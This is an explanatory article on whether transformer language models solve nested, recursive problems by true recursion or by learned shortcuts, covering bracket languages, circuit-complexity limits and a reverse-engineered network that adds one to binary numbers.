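# Shortcut algorithms on recursive problems: evidence that language models solve nested tasks with surface heuristics

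## Recursive problems, nesting depth and what counts as a shortcut

A recursive problem contains smaller problems of its own kind. In arithmetic with brackets, for example, working out 3 × (2 + (5 − 1)) requires first working out 2 + (5 − 1), which in turn requires 5 − 1. Sentences nest in the same way. Zhang, Tigges and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer-Based Models Are Not Yet Perfect At Learning to Emulate Structural Recursion*, give the example of Alvin, who studies in Chicago, which is a city on Lake Michigan, and who enjoys fishing. English grammar sets no limit on how deeply such clauses can be nested.

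Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, constantly process nested material in both program code and prose. A model that solves a nested problem correctly may have carried out the recursive procedure, or it may have used another method that gives the same answer on ordinary inputs. Researchers call this other method a shortcut, although they use the word for at least three different things.

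### Structural recursion and the stack

A function is structurally recursive if it takes an object apart and calls itself on the parts. It needs a base case, which gives the answer for the smallest objects outright, and a recursive case, which builds the answer for a larger object from the answers for its parts. For arithmetic expressions the whole definition fits on two lines:

- value(n) = n, if n is a plain number
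- value(A ∘ B) = value(A) ∘ value(B), where ∘ stands for +, − or ×

These lines cover expressions of any depth. They also guarantee that the procedure stops, because each call receives a piece of the previous call's input, until only single numbers remain. *Generative Recursion*, a part of the programming textbook *How to Design Programs*, contrasts this with the sorting method quicksort, which divides a list into the numbers below and above a chosen one, then sorts the two new lists. Those lists are new data rather than pieces of the original list, so a programmer who uses this kind of recursion has to show separately that it ends.

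Applying the definition to 3 × (2 + (5 − 1)) means working from the inside out: 5 − 1 is 4, 2 + 4 is 6, and 3 × 6 is 18. A machine that reads from left to right reaches the 3 and the multiplication sign before it can use them, so it has to store them. It usually does this with a stack, a memory in which the last item in is the first out. Sedgewick and Wayne, in *Dijkstra's 2-Stack Demo*, describe a procedure with one stack for values and another for operators. The procedure puts each number or operator on its stack as it reads it, and ignores opening brackets. At a closing bracket, it removes one operator and two values, applies the operator, and puts the result back on the value stack. It needs a pair of brackets for every operator, so the expression gains an outer pair: (3 × (2 + (5 − 1))).

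| Symbol read | Value stack (top at right) | Operator stack (top at right) |
|---|---|---|
| ( | empty | empty |
| 3 | 3 | empty |
| × | 3 | × |
| ( | 3 | × |
| 2 | 3, 2 | × |
| + | 3, 2 | ×, + |
| ( | 3, 2 | ×, + |
| 5 | 3, 2, 5 | ×, + |
| − | 3, 2, 5 | ×, +, − |
| 1 | 3, 2, 5, 1 | ×, +, − |
| ) | 3, 2, 4 | ×, + |
| ) | 3, 6 | × |
| ) | 18 | empty |

Three operations are pending just after the 1. The multiplication went in first and comes out last, which is correct because it belongs to the outermost problem. One more level of inner brackets would add one item to each stack.

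### Depth and length

Nesting depth is the number of levels of subproblems nested inside one another, and length is the number of symbols. The two often rise together, but problems of the same length can differ in depth. Eight numbers and seven two-input operators can form a balanced tree, ((a ∘ b) ∘ (c ∘ d)) ∘ ((e ∘ f) ∘ (g ∘ h)), which has depth 3, or a chain, a ∘ (b ∘ (c ∘ (d ∘ (e ∘ (f ∘ (g ∘ h)))))), which has depth 7. Each has 29 symbols when fully bracketed. The gap grows quickly with size, and a thousand operators can be arranged with a depth of 10 or of 1,000.

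Depth matters because it determines how many steps must happen in sequence. In the balanced tree, a machine can do the four innermost operations at once, then the next two, then the last, so it needs only three rounds. In the chain, each operation needs the result of the one inside it. Whether a deep input requires a stack also depends on the direction of nesting. A chain that nests to the left, such as ((a − b) − c) − d, is just as deep, but a machine reading from left to right needs only a running total.

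Randomly generated expressions tend to get longer as they get deeper, so a test that raises depth usually raises length too. *Exploring Depth Generalization in Large Language Models for Solving Recursive Logic Tasks* (2025) separated the two on Boolean expressions, which combine true and false with operators such as "and" and "or". Accuracy had an average correlation of −0.92 with depth and −0.21 with length. The weak correlation with length does not mean length has no effect, because accuracy dipped when length first passed the training range and then fluctuated without a trend. Length can also be measured in different ways. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) sorts examples by the number of tokens in the record of calls and returns that an evaluation produces, rather than by the size of the written expression.

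### How a transformer computes

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network that *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes formally. The input is a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position, so that later stages can distinguish 5 − 1 from 1 − 5.

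The vectors then pass through a series of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward part, which transforms the vector at each position separately. For positions i and j, attention computes a score

s(i, j) = q(i) · k(j) / √d,

where q(i) and k(j) are vectors that the network derives from the two positions and d is their length. It converts the scores for position i into weights that add up to one, and uses them to take a weighted average of information from the other positions. A bracket can in this way draw directly on a bracket hundreds of tokens earlier. All positions go through a layer at the same time. The number of layers stays the same whether the input has ten tokens or ten thousand.

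A transformer has no component that calls itself and, as Zhang and colleagues point out, no built-in stack for tracing a recursion. A trained transformer could still imitate a stack up to some depth, or find the matching bracket by a method that needs no stack.

A language model produces its output one token at a time, appending each token to the text and running the whole network again on the longer text. If the model writes out intermediate steps before its answer (chain of thought), it can write "5 − 1 = 4" and have that result in its input for the next pass. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) stress that in a standard transformer, information from the later layers can get back to the earlier ones only through the tokens the model generates.

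They also calculate that in a single pass of Gemma 3 27B, an openly available Google model, the longest sequence of dependent elementary operations is at most 11,322 + 20 · log₂T, where T is the number of tokens. Doubling the input thus adds 20 operations to a bound of more than 11,000, while doubling the depth of a chain doubles the number of steps that the recursive rule has to take one after another. The bound counts single additions and multiplications, and one step of a recursion may need a great many of them. It doesn't measure how many the model uses on a nested expression, but it shows that the available serial work grows very little with input length unless the model writes out intermediate steps.

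### Three things called a shortcut

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, use the word for a computation with no mistake in it. They study machines with finitely many states that read one symbol at a time, where the new state depends only on the old state and the symbol:

q(t) = δ(q(t−1), σ(t)).

The obvious way to run such a machine on T symbols takes T sequential steps. They define a shortcut as a network that computes the same states with a depth that grows more slowly than T.

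A parallel shortcut can solve a sequential task exactly in fewer steps. For example, a light switch might receive eight instructions, each either "flip" or "leave alone". One can follow them in order, or merge neighbouring pairs, since two flips cancel out. Merging reduces the eight instructions to four, then two, then one, so three rounds always give the correct result. Liu and colleagues prove that transformers can do this for any finite-state machine, with a number of layers that grows like the logarithm of the input length. The switch needs only one layer, in which attention can count the flips and the feed-forward part can check whether the count is odd. The theorem also covers nested brackets of limited depth, because a stack of limited height has only finitely many possible contents. Such a shortcut may involve no error within its range, and a model that uses one has learned the task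 there by any reasonable standard.

Zhang and colleagues use "shortcut" to mean something less reliable. They trained small transformers on inputs and outputs of recursive functions, and the networks learned rules that captured much of the function but missed cases that were rare in training. Such a rule can score very well on a random test, because the test seldom includes those cases.

Even when a shortcut is exact, a network that learns it from examples can fail on inputs that were rare in training. The counting method for the light switch requires the network to know which counts are odd. A hundred random bits nearly always contain between 35 and 65 ones, so a network that learns separately whether each count is odd or even sees almost no examples with 80 ones. Liu and colleagues observed this effect in transformers, which lost accuracy as the share of ones moved away from one half. Recurrent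 networks, which update a state symbol by symbol, stayed perfectly accurate.

The third usage, the most common in machine learning at large, concerns cues. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network learned to use position instead of shape, so it did well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to chance when position no longer predicted shape.

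Nested problems also contain cues. Suppose a Boolean expression has two independent halves, each equally likely to be true or false. If the outermost operator is "or", the expression is true three times out of four, and if it is "and", the expression is false three times out of four. A rule that answers "true" for "or" and "false" for "and" is therefore right 75% of the time without using anything inside the brackets.

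These uses of "shortcut" are not fully consistent. Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as failing on data that differ systematically from the training data, so an exact parallel computation that worked at every size would not count as one. Liu and colleagues note that the two senses overlap, because a parallel computation that a network has only partly learned can behave like a statistical shortcut. Later research on arithmetic in language models added the "bag of heuristics", a set of many simple rules that are each correct for some inputs and together produce the answer.

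### Why a fall in accuracy does not identify a shortcut

Suppose a model evaluates expressions correctly down to depth 6 and does worse with each further level. A shortcut that fails beyond depth 6 would produce this pattern, but so would having too few layers or accumulating small errors.

The shortage of layers is the best understood of these. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) trained small transformers on the word problems of finite groups, in which the task is to multiply out a long string of elements such as permutations. With a chain of thought, the networks were right at every length. Without one, accuracy collapsed to the level a shallow computation can reach once the input was too long for the network's depth. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) used a network that runs the same block of layers repeatedly, so the experimenter can choose the number of passes. After training on Boolean expressions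 of depths 1 to 8, the network stayed above 90% accuracy at depth 14. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of passes, so serial steps were clearly a constraint for that network. The same diagnosis is harder for an ordinary transformer because its number of layers is fixed.

A model can make slips even if it has learned the right rule and has enough layers to apply it. If it gets each operation right with probability p, and errors are independent, it gets all k operations right with probability pᵏ. At p = 0.99, that is 93% for seven operations and 28% for 127. Zhang and colleagues saw two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, carry out steps wrongly or fail to stop when writing out a recursive computation line by line.

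The balanced tree and the chain help to tell these explanations apart. Both contain seven operations, so independent slips should lower accuracy equally on each, while a shortage of layers should hurt the chain more. The comparison is not conclusive, because the right operation may be harder to locate inside seven pairs of nested brackets, and then slips would also rise with depth. It also does not rule out a shortcut, since a model that lacks the layers to run the recursive rule must answer by some other method, which may well be a shortcut. Even accuracy that stays flat as depth increases does not rule one out, because the rule that reads only the outermost operator scores 75% at every depth, provided the two halves stay evenly balanced.

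To identify a shortcut, a researcher has to say what the model computes and derive a prediction that does not follow from the other explanations. One way is to predict which inputs the model will get wrong, and preferably what wrong answers it will give. If a transformer tracks the light switch by counting, its accuracy should depend on the number of flips even among strings of equal length, and Liu and colleagues found that it did. Zhang, Tigges and colleagues (2023) reported an especially strong test of this kind in *Can Transformers Learn to Solve Problems Recursively?* The rule they reconstructed for adding one to a binary number correctly predicted 91% of the model's failures.

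The other way is to intervene. Attention plots are good for forming a guess, but Zhang and colleagues warn in the same paper that these plots show only correlations. A head may attend to a bracket without the answer depending on it. They therefore changed tokens and swapped position codes while the model was producing its output, and checked whether its behaviour changed as their reconstruction required. Interventions can also mislead, because a scrambled position code is unlike anything in training, and a model may fail on it for reasons unrelated to the rule being tested. A specific error that the rule predicts is therefore much better evidence than a drop in accuracy alone.

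## Theory: what a fixed number of layers can do with nested input

A transformer applies the same number of layers to every input, but a nested problem can have any depth. Theorists have therefore asked what such a network could compute with ideal weights. They usually study strings of brackets, which keep only the nesting of an expression.

### Dyck languages

The Dyck language with k bracket types is the set of all correctly nested strings of those brackets. Yao, Peng and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages*, define it with a one-line grammar:

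X → ε | ⟨ᵢ X ⟩ᵢ X, for i = 1, …, k

A correct string X is either empty (ε) or a pair of brackets of some type i, with one correct string between them and another after them. The depth at any point is the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing brackets up to there.

A string with one bracket type is correctly nested exactly when its depth never falls below zero and ends at zero, so a counter can replace the stack. A counter is not enough for two types, because a reader also has to remember which type of bracket is open at each level. For example, `( [ ) ]` passes the counting test but is nested incorrectly.

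Yao and colleagues also define a bounded version, in which the depth never exceeds a limit D. The limit turns a stack problem into a finite-state one. A stack that holds at most D brackets of k types has only

1 + k + k² + … + kᴰ

possible contents. For two types and a depth of three that makes 15. A machine can treat each of the 15 as a state, add a sixteenth for "an error has occurred", and look up in a table what each symbol does to each state. From the state `( [`, for instance, the symbol `]` leads to the state `(`, and the symbol `)` leads to the error state. Without the limit, every further level needs new states, and no finite table is large enough.

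Linguists have found that clauses embedded in the middle of other clauses rarely go more than three levels deep, and Yao and colleagues cite this as a reason to study the bounded version. The bounded version is a reasonable model of prose, though program code and formal logic can nest much further.

### Hahn's limits and the effect of a depth cap

The best-known negative result is in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2019). Hahn proved that self-attention cannot model hierarchical structure, or even periodic finite-state languages such as parity, unless the number of layers or heads grows with the input length.

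The proofs cover two idealised kinds of attention. In hard attention, each head reads only the highest-scoring position, and no network of this kind can recognise even the Dyck language with one bracket type. Soft attention, which real models use, takes a weighted average over positions. One bracket among n contributes about 1/n to an even average, yet changing that bracket can make a correct string incorrect. If a small change in the network's vectors can cause only a proportionately small change in its output, its predictions must become less certain as strings get longer.

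Hahn concluded that models too weak for these formal languages may still approximate natural language well. Yao and colleagues instead proved that transformers can handle the bounded languages exactly, and gave two constructions.

The first uses hard attention and D + 1 layers, and removes matched brackets from the inside out. On a string of depth three it works as follows:

| Stage | Brackets still unmatched |
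|---|---|
| Input | `( [ ( ) ] [ ] )` |
| After layer 1 | `( [ ] )` |
| After layer 2 | `( )` |
| After layer 3 | none |

Layer 4 checks that every bracket has a partner of the same type. In each layer, each position finds the nearest unmatched bracket on either side. To find the one on its left, it gives each earlier position j the score j/n − m(j), where m(j) is 1 if that bracket already has a partner and 0 otherwise. Any unmatched bracket therefore scores higher than every matched one, and the closest unmatched bracket scores highest. This is close to applying the recursive rule to all branches at once, one level per layer. It fails on strings nested deeper than D because there are too few layers to match all the brackets.

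The second construction needs only two layers of soft attention for any value of D. The first layer computes the depth at every position from an average over the earlier tokens. The second layer uses these depths to find the most recent bracket that is still open. After `( [ ( )`, for example, the depth is 2, and the last opening bracket that brought the depth to 2 was `[`, so if the next token is a closing bracket, it must be `]`. The construction is an exact parallel shortcut because it solves the nested task by counting and looking up instead of working through the levels in turn.

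Both constructions need numbers whose precision grows with the logarithm of the input length n, since otherwise the network cannot distinguish all the positions. The second also relies on layer normalisation, a standard rescaling step that can magnify a difference of size 1/n, so Hahn's continuity assumption does not hold for it. With a few extra assumptions, such as giving the network n as an input, Yao and colleagues can drop the limit on nesting depth. Hahn's theorem for soft attention therefore applies only under conditions that ordinary transformers need not meet.

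### Merging steps in pairs

A finite-state machine, or finite automaton, can recognise a bounded Dyck language, so the logarithmic-depth theorem of Liu and colleagues applies here too. In the light-switch example, 1 means "flip" and 0 means "leave alone". Each round of merging adds neighbouring pairs, with 1 + 1 = 0 because two flips cancel out.

| Round | Result |
|---|---|
| Start | 1 0 1 1 0 1 0 0 |
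| 1 | 1 0 1 0 |
| 2 | 1 1 |
| 3 | 0 |

The final 0 means that the switch ends where it began, which is right, because the row contains four flips.

For brackets, the network has to merge tables rather than bits. Each symbol corresponds to a table that lists, for each possible state of the stack, the state that follows. Two neighbouring tables combine into one by applying the first and then the second. It makes no difference which neighbours are combined first, so merging in pairs takes about 10 rounds for a thousand symbols and about 20 for a million. The width of the feed-forward layers in this construction grows with the square of the number of states. Two bracket types with ten levels already give 2,048 states, including the error state, and the square of that is about 4.2 million. Yao and colleagues avoid needing this width by using special properties of brackets that automata in general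 don't share.

Liu and colleagues show that, for many automata, the number of layers need not depend on T. They use a theorem that Krohn and Rhodes published in 1965, which breaks an automaton into simple parts, roughly as a whole number breaks into primes. For automata called solvable, the only parts are counters that wrap around, like parity, and memory cells that an input can reset. One transformer layer can simulate either. Bounded brackets are solvable. Automata that contain a sufficiently complicated group of rearrangements are not, and the smallest of these has 60 states, one for each even permutation of five objects.

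These theorems allow a different network for each maximum input length. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025), a guide to writing algorithms directly into a transformer's weights, explains that such constructions commonly let the number or values of the weights depend on the longest input allowed. A proof that some network handles 100 symbols therefore does not imply that the same network handles 200.

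To see whether training can find such solutions, Liu and colleagues trained small transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using sequences of 100 symbols. They showed each network at most a million sequences, far too few to memorise the task, and supplied the correct state after every symbol. For every automaton, the best of 20 runs got more than 99% of new sequences of the same kind right, though training was unstable from run to run. Automata with more complicated algebra needed more layers, as the theory predicts. For a walker on a line with a wall at each end, some attention heads located the most recent contact with a wall, as the hand-built solution does. Liu and colleagues do not claim that the trained networks match their constructions in general.

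Besides making errors on rare counts in the light-switch task, the transformers lost accuracy sharply on both parity and brackets once sequences were longer than those in training. Randomly shifting the position codes during training, so that the network was trained on all the later positions, reduced this problem but did not eliminate it. Hiding many of the intermediate states during training also hurt the transformers' performance on permutations of five objects, while a recurrent network still performed well. When the transformer wrote out each state and its attention was biased towards recent tokens, it learned the step-by-step solution and stayed accurate on longer sequences.

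### Two ways of tracking a shuffle

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, studied the internal computations of networks that had learned to track permutations. The network reads a series of shuffles of three or five objects and gives the resulting order after each shuffle. For most experiments, they fine-tuned Pythia-160M, a small open language model, on sequences of 100 shuffles.

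They found two algorithms. The associative algorithm merges neighbouring stretches of shuffles, layer by layer, as in the table above. The parity-associative algorithm begins with a heuristic. Any permutation can be built from swaps of two objects, and the number of swaps for a given permutation is either always even or always odd. A network can tell whether the final order is even or odd by counting the odd shuffles, regardless of their sequence. For five objects, this rules out 60 of the 120 possible orders, and pairwise merging then has to identify the correct one among the remaining 60.

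To tell the two algorithms apart, Li and colleagues ran a network on two sequences that differed only in the first shuffle. They copied its internal vectors from one run into the other, for all positions up to a chosen point in a chosen layer, and checked which answer came out. The stretch they had to copy to change the answer grew exponentially from layer to layer, as expected if a network merges in pairs. Some networks also had a middle region where copying restored part of the answer but left the parity wrong, as expected from the parity-first algorithm.

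Other evidence supported the same grouping of the networks. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the parity off the internal vectors. The probes worked from fairly early layers in the parity-first networks, but only at the last layer or not at all in the others. Only the parity-first networks had attention heads that picked out odd shuffles. Li and colleagues caution that a network using a given algorithm must show these signs, but that the signs don't prove it uses that algorithm, since the real mechanism may be messier. They found no sign of step-by-step simulation through the layers.

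Both types of network were almost perfect up to roughly the training length, and then their accuracy dropped steeply. The associative networks generally stayed accurate on longer inputs, and they began to get the order and its parity wrong at the same length. The parity-first networks began to get the order wrong at shorter lengths than the parity, so at some lengths they gave wrong answers with the right parity. Parity is a valid feature at every length, so the weak point is the operation that works out the rest of the order. Li and colleagues suspect that this operation relies on heuristics or memorised cases.

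### Boolean formulas, TC⁰ and NC¹

Barrington proved in 1986 that tracking shuffles of five objects is as hard as any problem in a class called NC¹. Evaluating nested Boolean formulas of unlimited depth is equally hard. NC¹ consists of the problems that circuits can solve with a depth proportional to the logarithm of the input length. A circuit here is a fixed arrangement of two-input logic gates, not a group of neurons inside a language model.

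A smaller class, TC⁰, allows only constant depth, but its gates can take any number of inputs and test whether a weighted sum exceeds a threshold. In both classes the number of gates may grow only polynomially with the input length. TC⁰ contains parity and all the Dyck languages, bounded or not. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) brings together proofs that TC⁰ also contains everything a transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute in one pass, provided its numerical precision grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. If TC⁰ is strictly smaller than NC¹, no such transformer can evaluate every Boolean formula in one pass, however it is trained.

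A deeply nested formula can still be easy in this sense. In a chain such as a ∘ (b ∘ (c ∘ d)), where each operator is "and" or "or", "false and (…)" is false and "true or (…)" is true whatever the brackets contain. "True and (…)" and "false or (…)" take the value of the brackets. The answer is therefore the outermost operand that determines the result, or the innermost value if none does, and a network can look it up without evaluating each level in turn. The hard formulas branch on both sides, and their depth may be only logarithmic in their length. Having too few layers should therefore hurt performance on a chain more than on a balanced tree only if the network follows the recursive rule.

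As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have proved that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. Most complexity theorists expect that they do, and Altabaa and colleagues still treated it as a conjecture in October. AI systems have settled other famous problems in the field this year. Fortnow's *Open No More* (2026) lists OpenAI's proofs of the unique games conjecture and of the claim that randomness adds no power to computation with logarithmic memory. Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI each proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, in November. These results concern other classes. Fortnow's post *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, explains that the algebraic proof supplies no technique for separating traditional complexity classes, which include TC⁰ and NC¹.

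The limit applies to a single forward pass, but a model runs many passes when it writes a chain of thought. Theorists have shown that a transformer can simulate any computation with enough written steps. A model could therefore evaluate a formula one operator at a time, and its number of layers would no longer limit the nesting depth it can handle. The theorem shows only that suitable weights exist, so a real model may still write out a poor procedure or make mistakes while following a good one.

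### The theorems against trained models

Altabaa and colleagues compared seven theories of what transformers can do against training results. Six of the theories cover bracket languages. All six predict that these languages are easy when nesting depth is bounded, but their predictions differ when it is unbounded. In the unbounded case, the theory based on TC⁰ predicts success with any number of bracket types. Another theory is based on C-RASP, a small programming language whose programs compile into transformers. It predicts success with one bracket type and failure with two, because C-RASP can move information between positions only by counting.

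The first experiment trained a four-layer transformer on strings of up to 256 symbols and tested it on new strings of the same size. The second trained networks on sizes 8 to 32 and tested them up to 256, using 27 combinations of model size and position code. The third gave the tasks to five large pretrained language models with their reasoning mode switched off. A task counted as easy if at least one network or model reached 90% at the largest size.

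| Brackets | Theories predicting "easy" | New strings, same size | Longer strings | Pretrained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One type, bounded | 6 of 6 | easy | hard | hard |
| Two types, bounded | 6 of 6 | easy | hard | hard |
| One type, unbounded | 3 of 6 | hard | easy | hard |
| Two types, unbounded | 2 of 6 | hard | hard | hard |

The bounded results agree with Yao and colleagues' theorems as long as the test strings are no longer than the training strings. Depth could not exceed four in these tasks, so the failures on longer strings come from length. A string counted as correct only if the network was right at every position. If errors are independent, 90% accuracy on strings of 256 symbols therefore requires an error rate of only about 0.04% per symbol. Yao and colleagues had reported near-perfect accuracy on longer strings, but only when they used the single number i/n as the position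 code. The commonly used learned and sinusoidal codes did not generalise well in their experiments either.

The unbounded language with one bracket type gave the oddest result. The four-layer network in the first experiment solved it only up to 64 symbols. In the second experiment, one of the 27 combinations, which had no position code, reached 256 symbols after training on strings of at most 32, though in only one of five runs. A transformer can represent a solution, such as the C-RASP program that just counts brackets. Whether training found a solution depended on the position code and on chance.

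The pretrained models' failures may be weaker evidence about nesting, because they had to give the set of permissible next symbols at every position, which is an unusual format. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5 solved most of the other tasks but still failed on brackets, and Altabaa and colleagues suspect that the format was the reason.

Across all the tasks, predictions that something would be hard came true much more often than predictions that it would be easy. In the first experiment, predictions based on TC⁰ matched 10 of 19 outcomes, and those based on C-RASP matched 16. One would expect hardness predictions to do better if the theorems describe what a model could do with any possible weights, but training reaches only some of those weights.

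### Which solution training finds

Parity shows how wide that gap can be. A single layer is enough in theory, and Liu and colleagues' networks learned the task on 100 bits. Altabaa and colleagues' networks could not even fit their training data on eight bits, where only 256 strings exist, and scored between 49.7% and 59.1%. Feedback may explain the difference. Liu and colleagues gave the correct state after every bit, whereas the networks in the later experiment had to give only one answer at the end. When Altabaa and colleagues trained networks to check whether a graph contains a given edge, more detailed feedback made an unlearnable problem learnable.

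One of the seven theories does deal with learning. Hahn and Rofin proved in 2024 that if flipping almost any input bit changes the answer, as with parity, the weights that solve the task lie at sharp, isolated points that training is unlikely to reach. Their result covers yes-or-no functions of random bits and makes no prediction about Dyck languages or about which of several workable solutions a network will learn.

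Li and colleagues found that the choice between the two algorithms can depend on details as small as the order of the training examples. GPT-2 networks split about evenly between them. Pythia networks pretrained on ordinary text tended towards the associative algorithm, while those that started from random weights tended towards the parity-first one. First training a pretrained Pythia network on parity consistently switched it to the parity-first algorithm, which usually generalised less well to long sequences.

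## A reverse-engineered shortcut: adding one to a binary number

Theorems about what a transformer could compute don't establish which solution training will find. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues investigated this question by reverse-engineering networks trained on a small recursive task, the successor function, which adds one to a binary number. Their longer version, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2024, added an attempted repair and tests of pretrained models.

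The function has a three-line definition, in which b stands for all the digits before the last one:

- s(1) = 10
- s(b0) = b1
- s(b1) = s(b)0

The first line is the base case. The second turns a final 0 into a 1 and stops. The third is the carry: a final 1 becomes 0, and the function calls itself to add one to the digits before it. Adding one to 1011 (eleven) takes two such calls and gives 1100 (twelve):

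s(1011) = s(101)0 = s(10)00 = 1100

The recursion depth equals the number of consecutive ones at the end of the input, so it is zero for 1010, two for 1011 and five for 1011111. If every digit is a one, the base case handles the last remaining one.

Unlike nested arithmetic, adding one to a binary number needs no stack. A machine that starts from the last digit can write each 0 immediately and only has to remember whether it is still carrying. So if a transformer fails at this task, the cause cannot be a lack of space to store unfinished subproblems. A person can work out the rule from the successors of one to six, which cover all three lines of the definition.

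### The network and its training data

Zhang and colleagues used an encoder-decoder transformer. The encoder processes the whole input at once. The decoder then generates the output one token at a time, using the encoder's vectors and the tokens it has already generated. Each half had two layers with two attention heads per layer, and the vectors were 128 numbers long. In trial runs, encoder-only and decoder-only networks had performed worse on inputs longer than those in training. The GPT models are decoder-only, so they differ from this network in design as well as size.

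The vocabulary had separate tokens for the leading 1, later 0s, and later 1s. The largest training set paired each number from 1 to 131,072 with its successor. Zhang and colleagues added padding of random length so that the network would train on a wider range of position codes.

They trained separate networks on numbers in natural order, written as on paper, and in reverse order, with the last digit first. The recursive definition works through the number in reverse order.

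Deep cases are rare in such a training set. Half the numbers end in 0 and need no carry, a quarter end in exactly one 1, and an eighth end in exactly two. Only 128 of the 131,072 end in ten or more ones, and 17 consist entirely of ones (1, 3, 7 and so on up to 131,071 in decimal). A network could get all 17 wrong and still score 99.987% on its training data.

### From attention patterns to interventions

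The first clue was the behavior of an attention head in the last decoder layer. Zhang and colleagues named this head the "recursion head". In natural order, once the output had switched from 1 to 0, the head kept attending to the digit just before the switch until the end of the number. In reverse order, it attended to 1s that the network had already written.

To test whether these patterns mattered, Zhang and colleagues flipped, inserted or deleted digits in the natural-order network's output while the decoder was generating it. The network still completed the rest of the number, so its next digit depended little on the digits before it.

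Changing the position codes had a much larger effect. When Zhang and colleagues moved the code that belongs just before the carried digits to a random place, the network wrote a 1 followed by zeros from the next step on. When they gave a middle digit the code that belongs just before the end, the network stopped at once. Each change moved a particular behaviour to a new place instead of causing a general breakdown, which is good evidence that the network relies on two positions, one where the carried digits begin and one where the output ends.

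The reverse-order network did depend on its own output. Zhang and colleagues replaced zeros in the carried part of the output with ones to test whether the network would act as if the carry had finished. For example, the input 10111 is 1 1 1 0 1 in reverse order, and the correct output is 0 0 0 1 1. If an experimenter changes the second 0 to a 1, a network that stops carrying after the first 1 in its output should copy the remaining input digits, 1 0 1, instead of writing 0 1 1.

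In about 93.15% of cases the network copied the remaining digits correctly. In the others it began by writing ones and made mistakes after a few tokens. The experiment reveals the network's mechanism rather than an error, because in normal use the first 1 in the output is a valid sign that the carry is over.

### The two reconstructed rules

Zhang and colleagues wrote out both rules as pseudocode. Simplified, the natural-order rule is:

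```
find z, the position of the last 0 in the input
find e, the position where the output should end
for each position i, starting from the first digit:
    if i is before z:  copy digit i of the input
    if i is z:         write 1
    if i is after z:   write 0
    if i is e:         stop
```

The reverse-order rule is:

```
find z, the position where the first 1 of the output belongs
for each position i, starting from the last digit:
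    if the output already contains a 1:  copy digit i of the input
    otherwise, if i is z:                write 1
    otherwise:                           write 0
```

On 1011, the natural-order rule finds the last 0 at position 2 and gets the right answer:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Action | copy | write 1 | write 0 | write 0 |
| Output | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

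The same steps work whether two or two hundred ones follow the last 0, provided the network locates the positions correctly. Neither rule calls itself on a smaller number, and Zhang and colleagues describe both as non-recursive. A non-recursive rule can still be correct. A programmer might well write the function as a loop that looks for the last 0. With one extra line to handle inputs that have no 0, which the natural-order network's rule does not handle, the loop would be exact at every length.

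### Numbers without a zero

The number 111 (seven) has no 0 for the rule to find. Its successor is 1000 (eight):

s(111) = s(11)0 = s(1)00 = 1000

For an input such as 111, the rule requires a 1 in the padding before the number. According to Zhang and colleagues, the network's prediction there is split between the token for an ordinary 1 and the token for a leading 1. It outputs the leading 1, adds zeros and stops one digit too soon, which gives 100 (four) instead of 1000 (eight).

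In natural order, the network failed on every number of this kind, although it is nearly perfect elsewhere. There are few such numbers, only one at each length. Still, a missing case in the rule should produce this pattern, since independent errors would affect only some of them.

The study reports correctly predicting 91% of failures. Specifically, 91% of the wrong answers from the natural-order network trained at the higher learning rate had one 0 too few. The figure describes the form of the wrong answers, and only for this task, digit order and training setting.

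The reconstructed rule predicts that the network will fail on these inputs, but it does not fully determine what the network will write. Followed literally, the rule would begin the output with an ordinary 1. Zhang and colleagues found by examining the network's answers that it begins with the leading-1 token instead. A simpler rule, writing as many digits as the input has, also predicts the missing digit. It gives the right length for every other input, because only numbers made up entirely of ones have a successor longer than themselves. The missing 0 is therefore consistent with both rules. The position-code experiments can distinguish them because they show what starts the run of zeros.

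The failure is less tied to depth than it first appears. The reconstructed rule gets the depth-two number 11 wrong but the depth-seven number 101111111 right. In tests grouped by length, however, Zhang and colleagues found that networks in both orders tended to fail at the greatest depth possible for that length. Numbers made only of ones are the deepest of their length, so a graph of accuracy against depth would make a missing case look like a depth limit.

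### Learning rate and a cap on depth

The rule a network learned also depended on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Zhang and colleagues multiplied the learning-rate schedule by a constant C. In natural order, the recursion head appeared when C was close to 1 and was absent when C was low. Networks trained at the lower rate also responded less consistently to the position-code changes on long inputs. In 2023 they suggested that the two settings might produce different algorithms, but in 2024 they more cautiously described a difference in how precisely a network carries out its algorithm.

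They also trained networks on numbers with a limited recursion depth, in one case at most three, and tested them on deeper ones. In natural order, the network with the low learning rate lost accuracy more steeply on the test, though its training accuracy stayed nearly perfect. Networks with almost the same training accuracy can therefore differ considerably in how well they generalize to greater depths. In reverse order, the depth limit reduced accuracy only a little at either learning rate, so a rule that is not recursive can still work at depths absent from training. This makes sense for a rule that writes zeros until it reaches a certain position, because it doesn't need to handle each depth separately.

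### Probes for recursion depth

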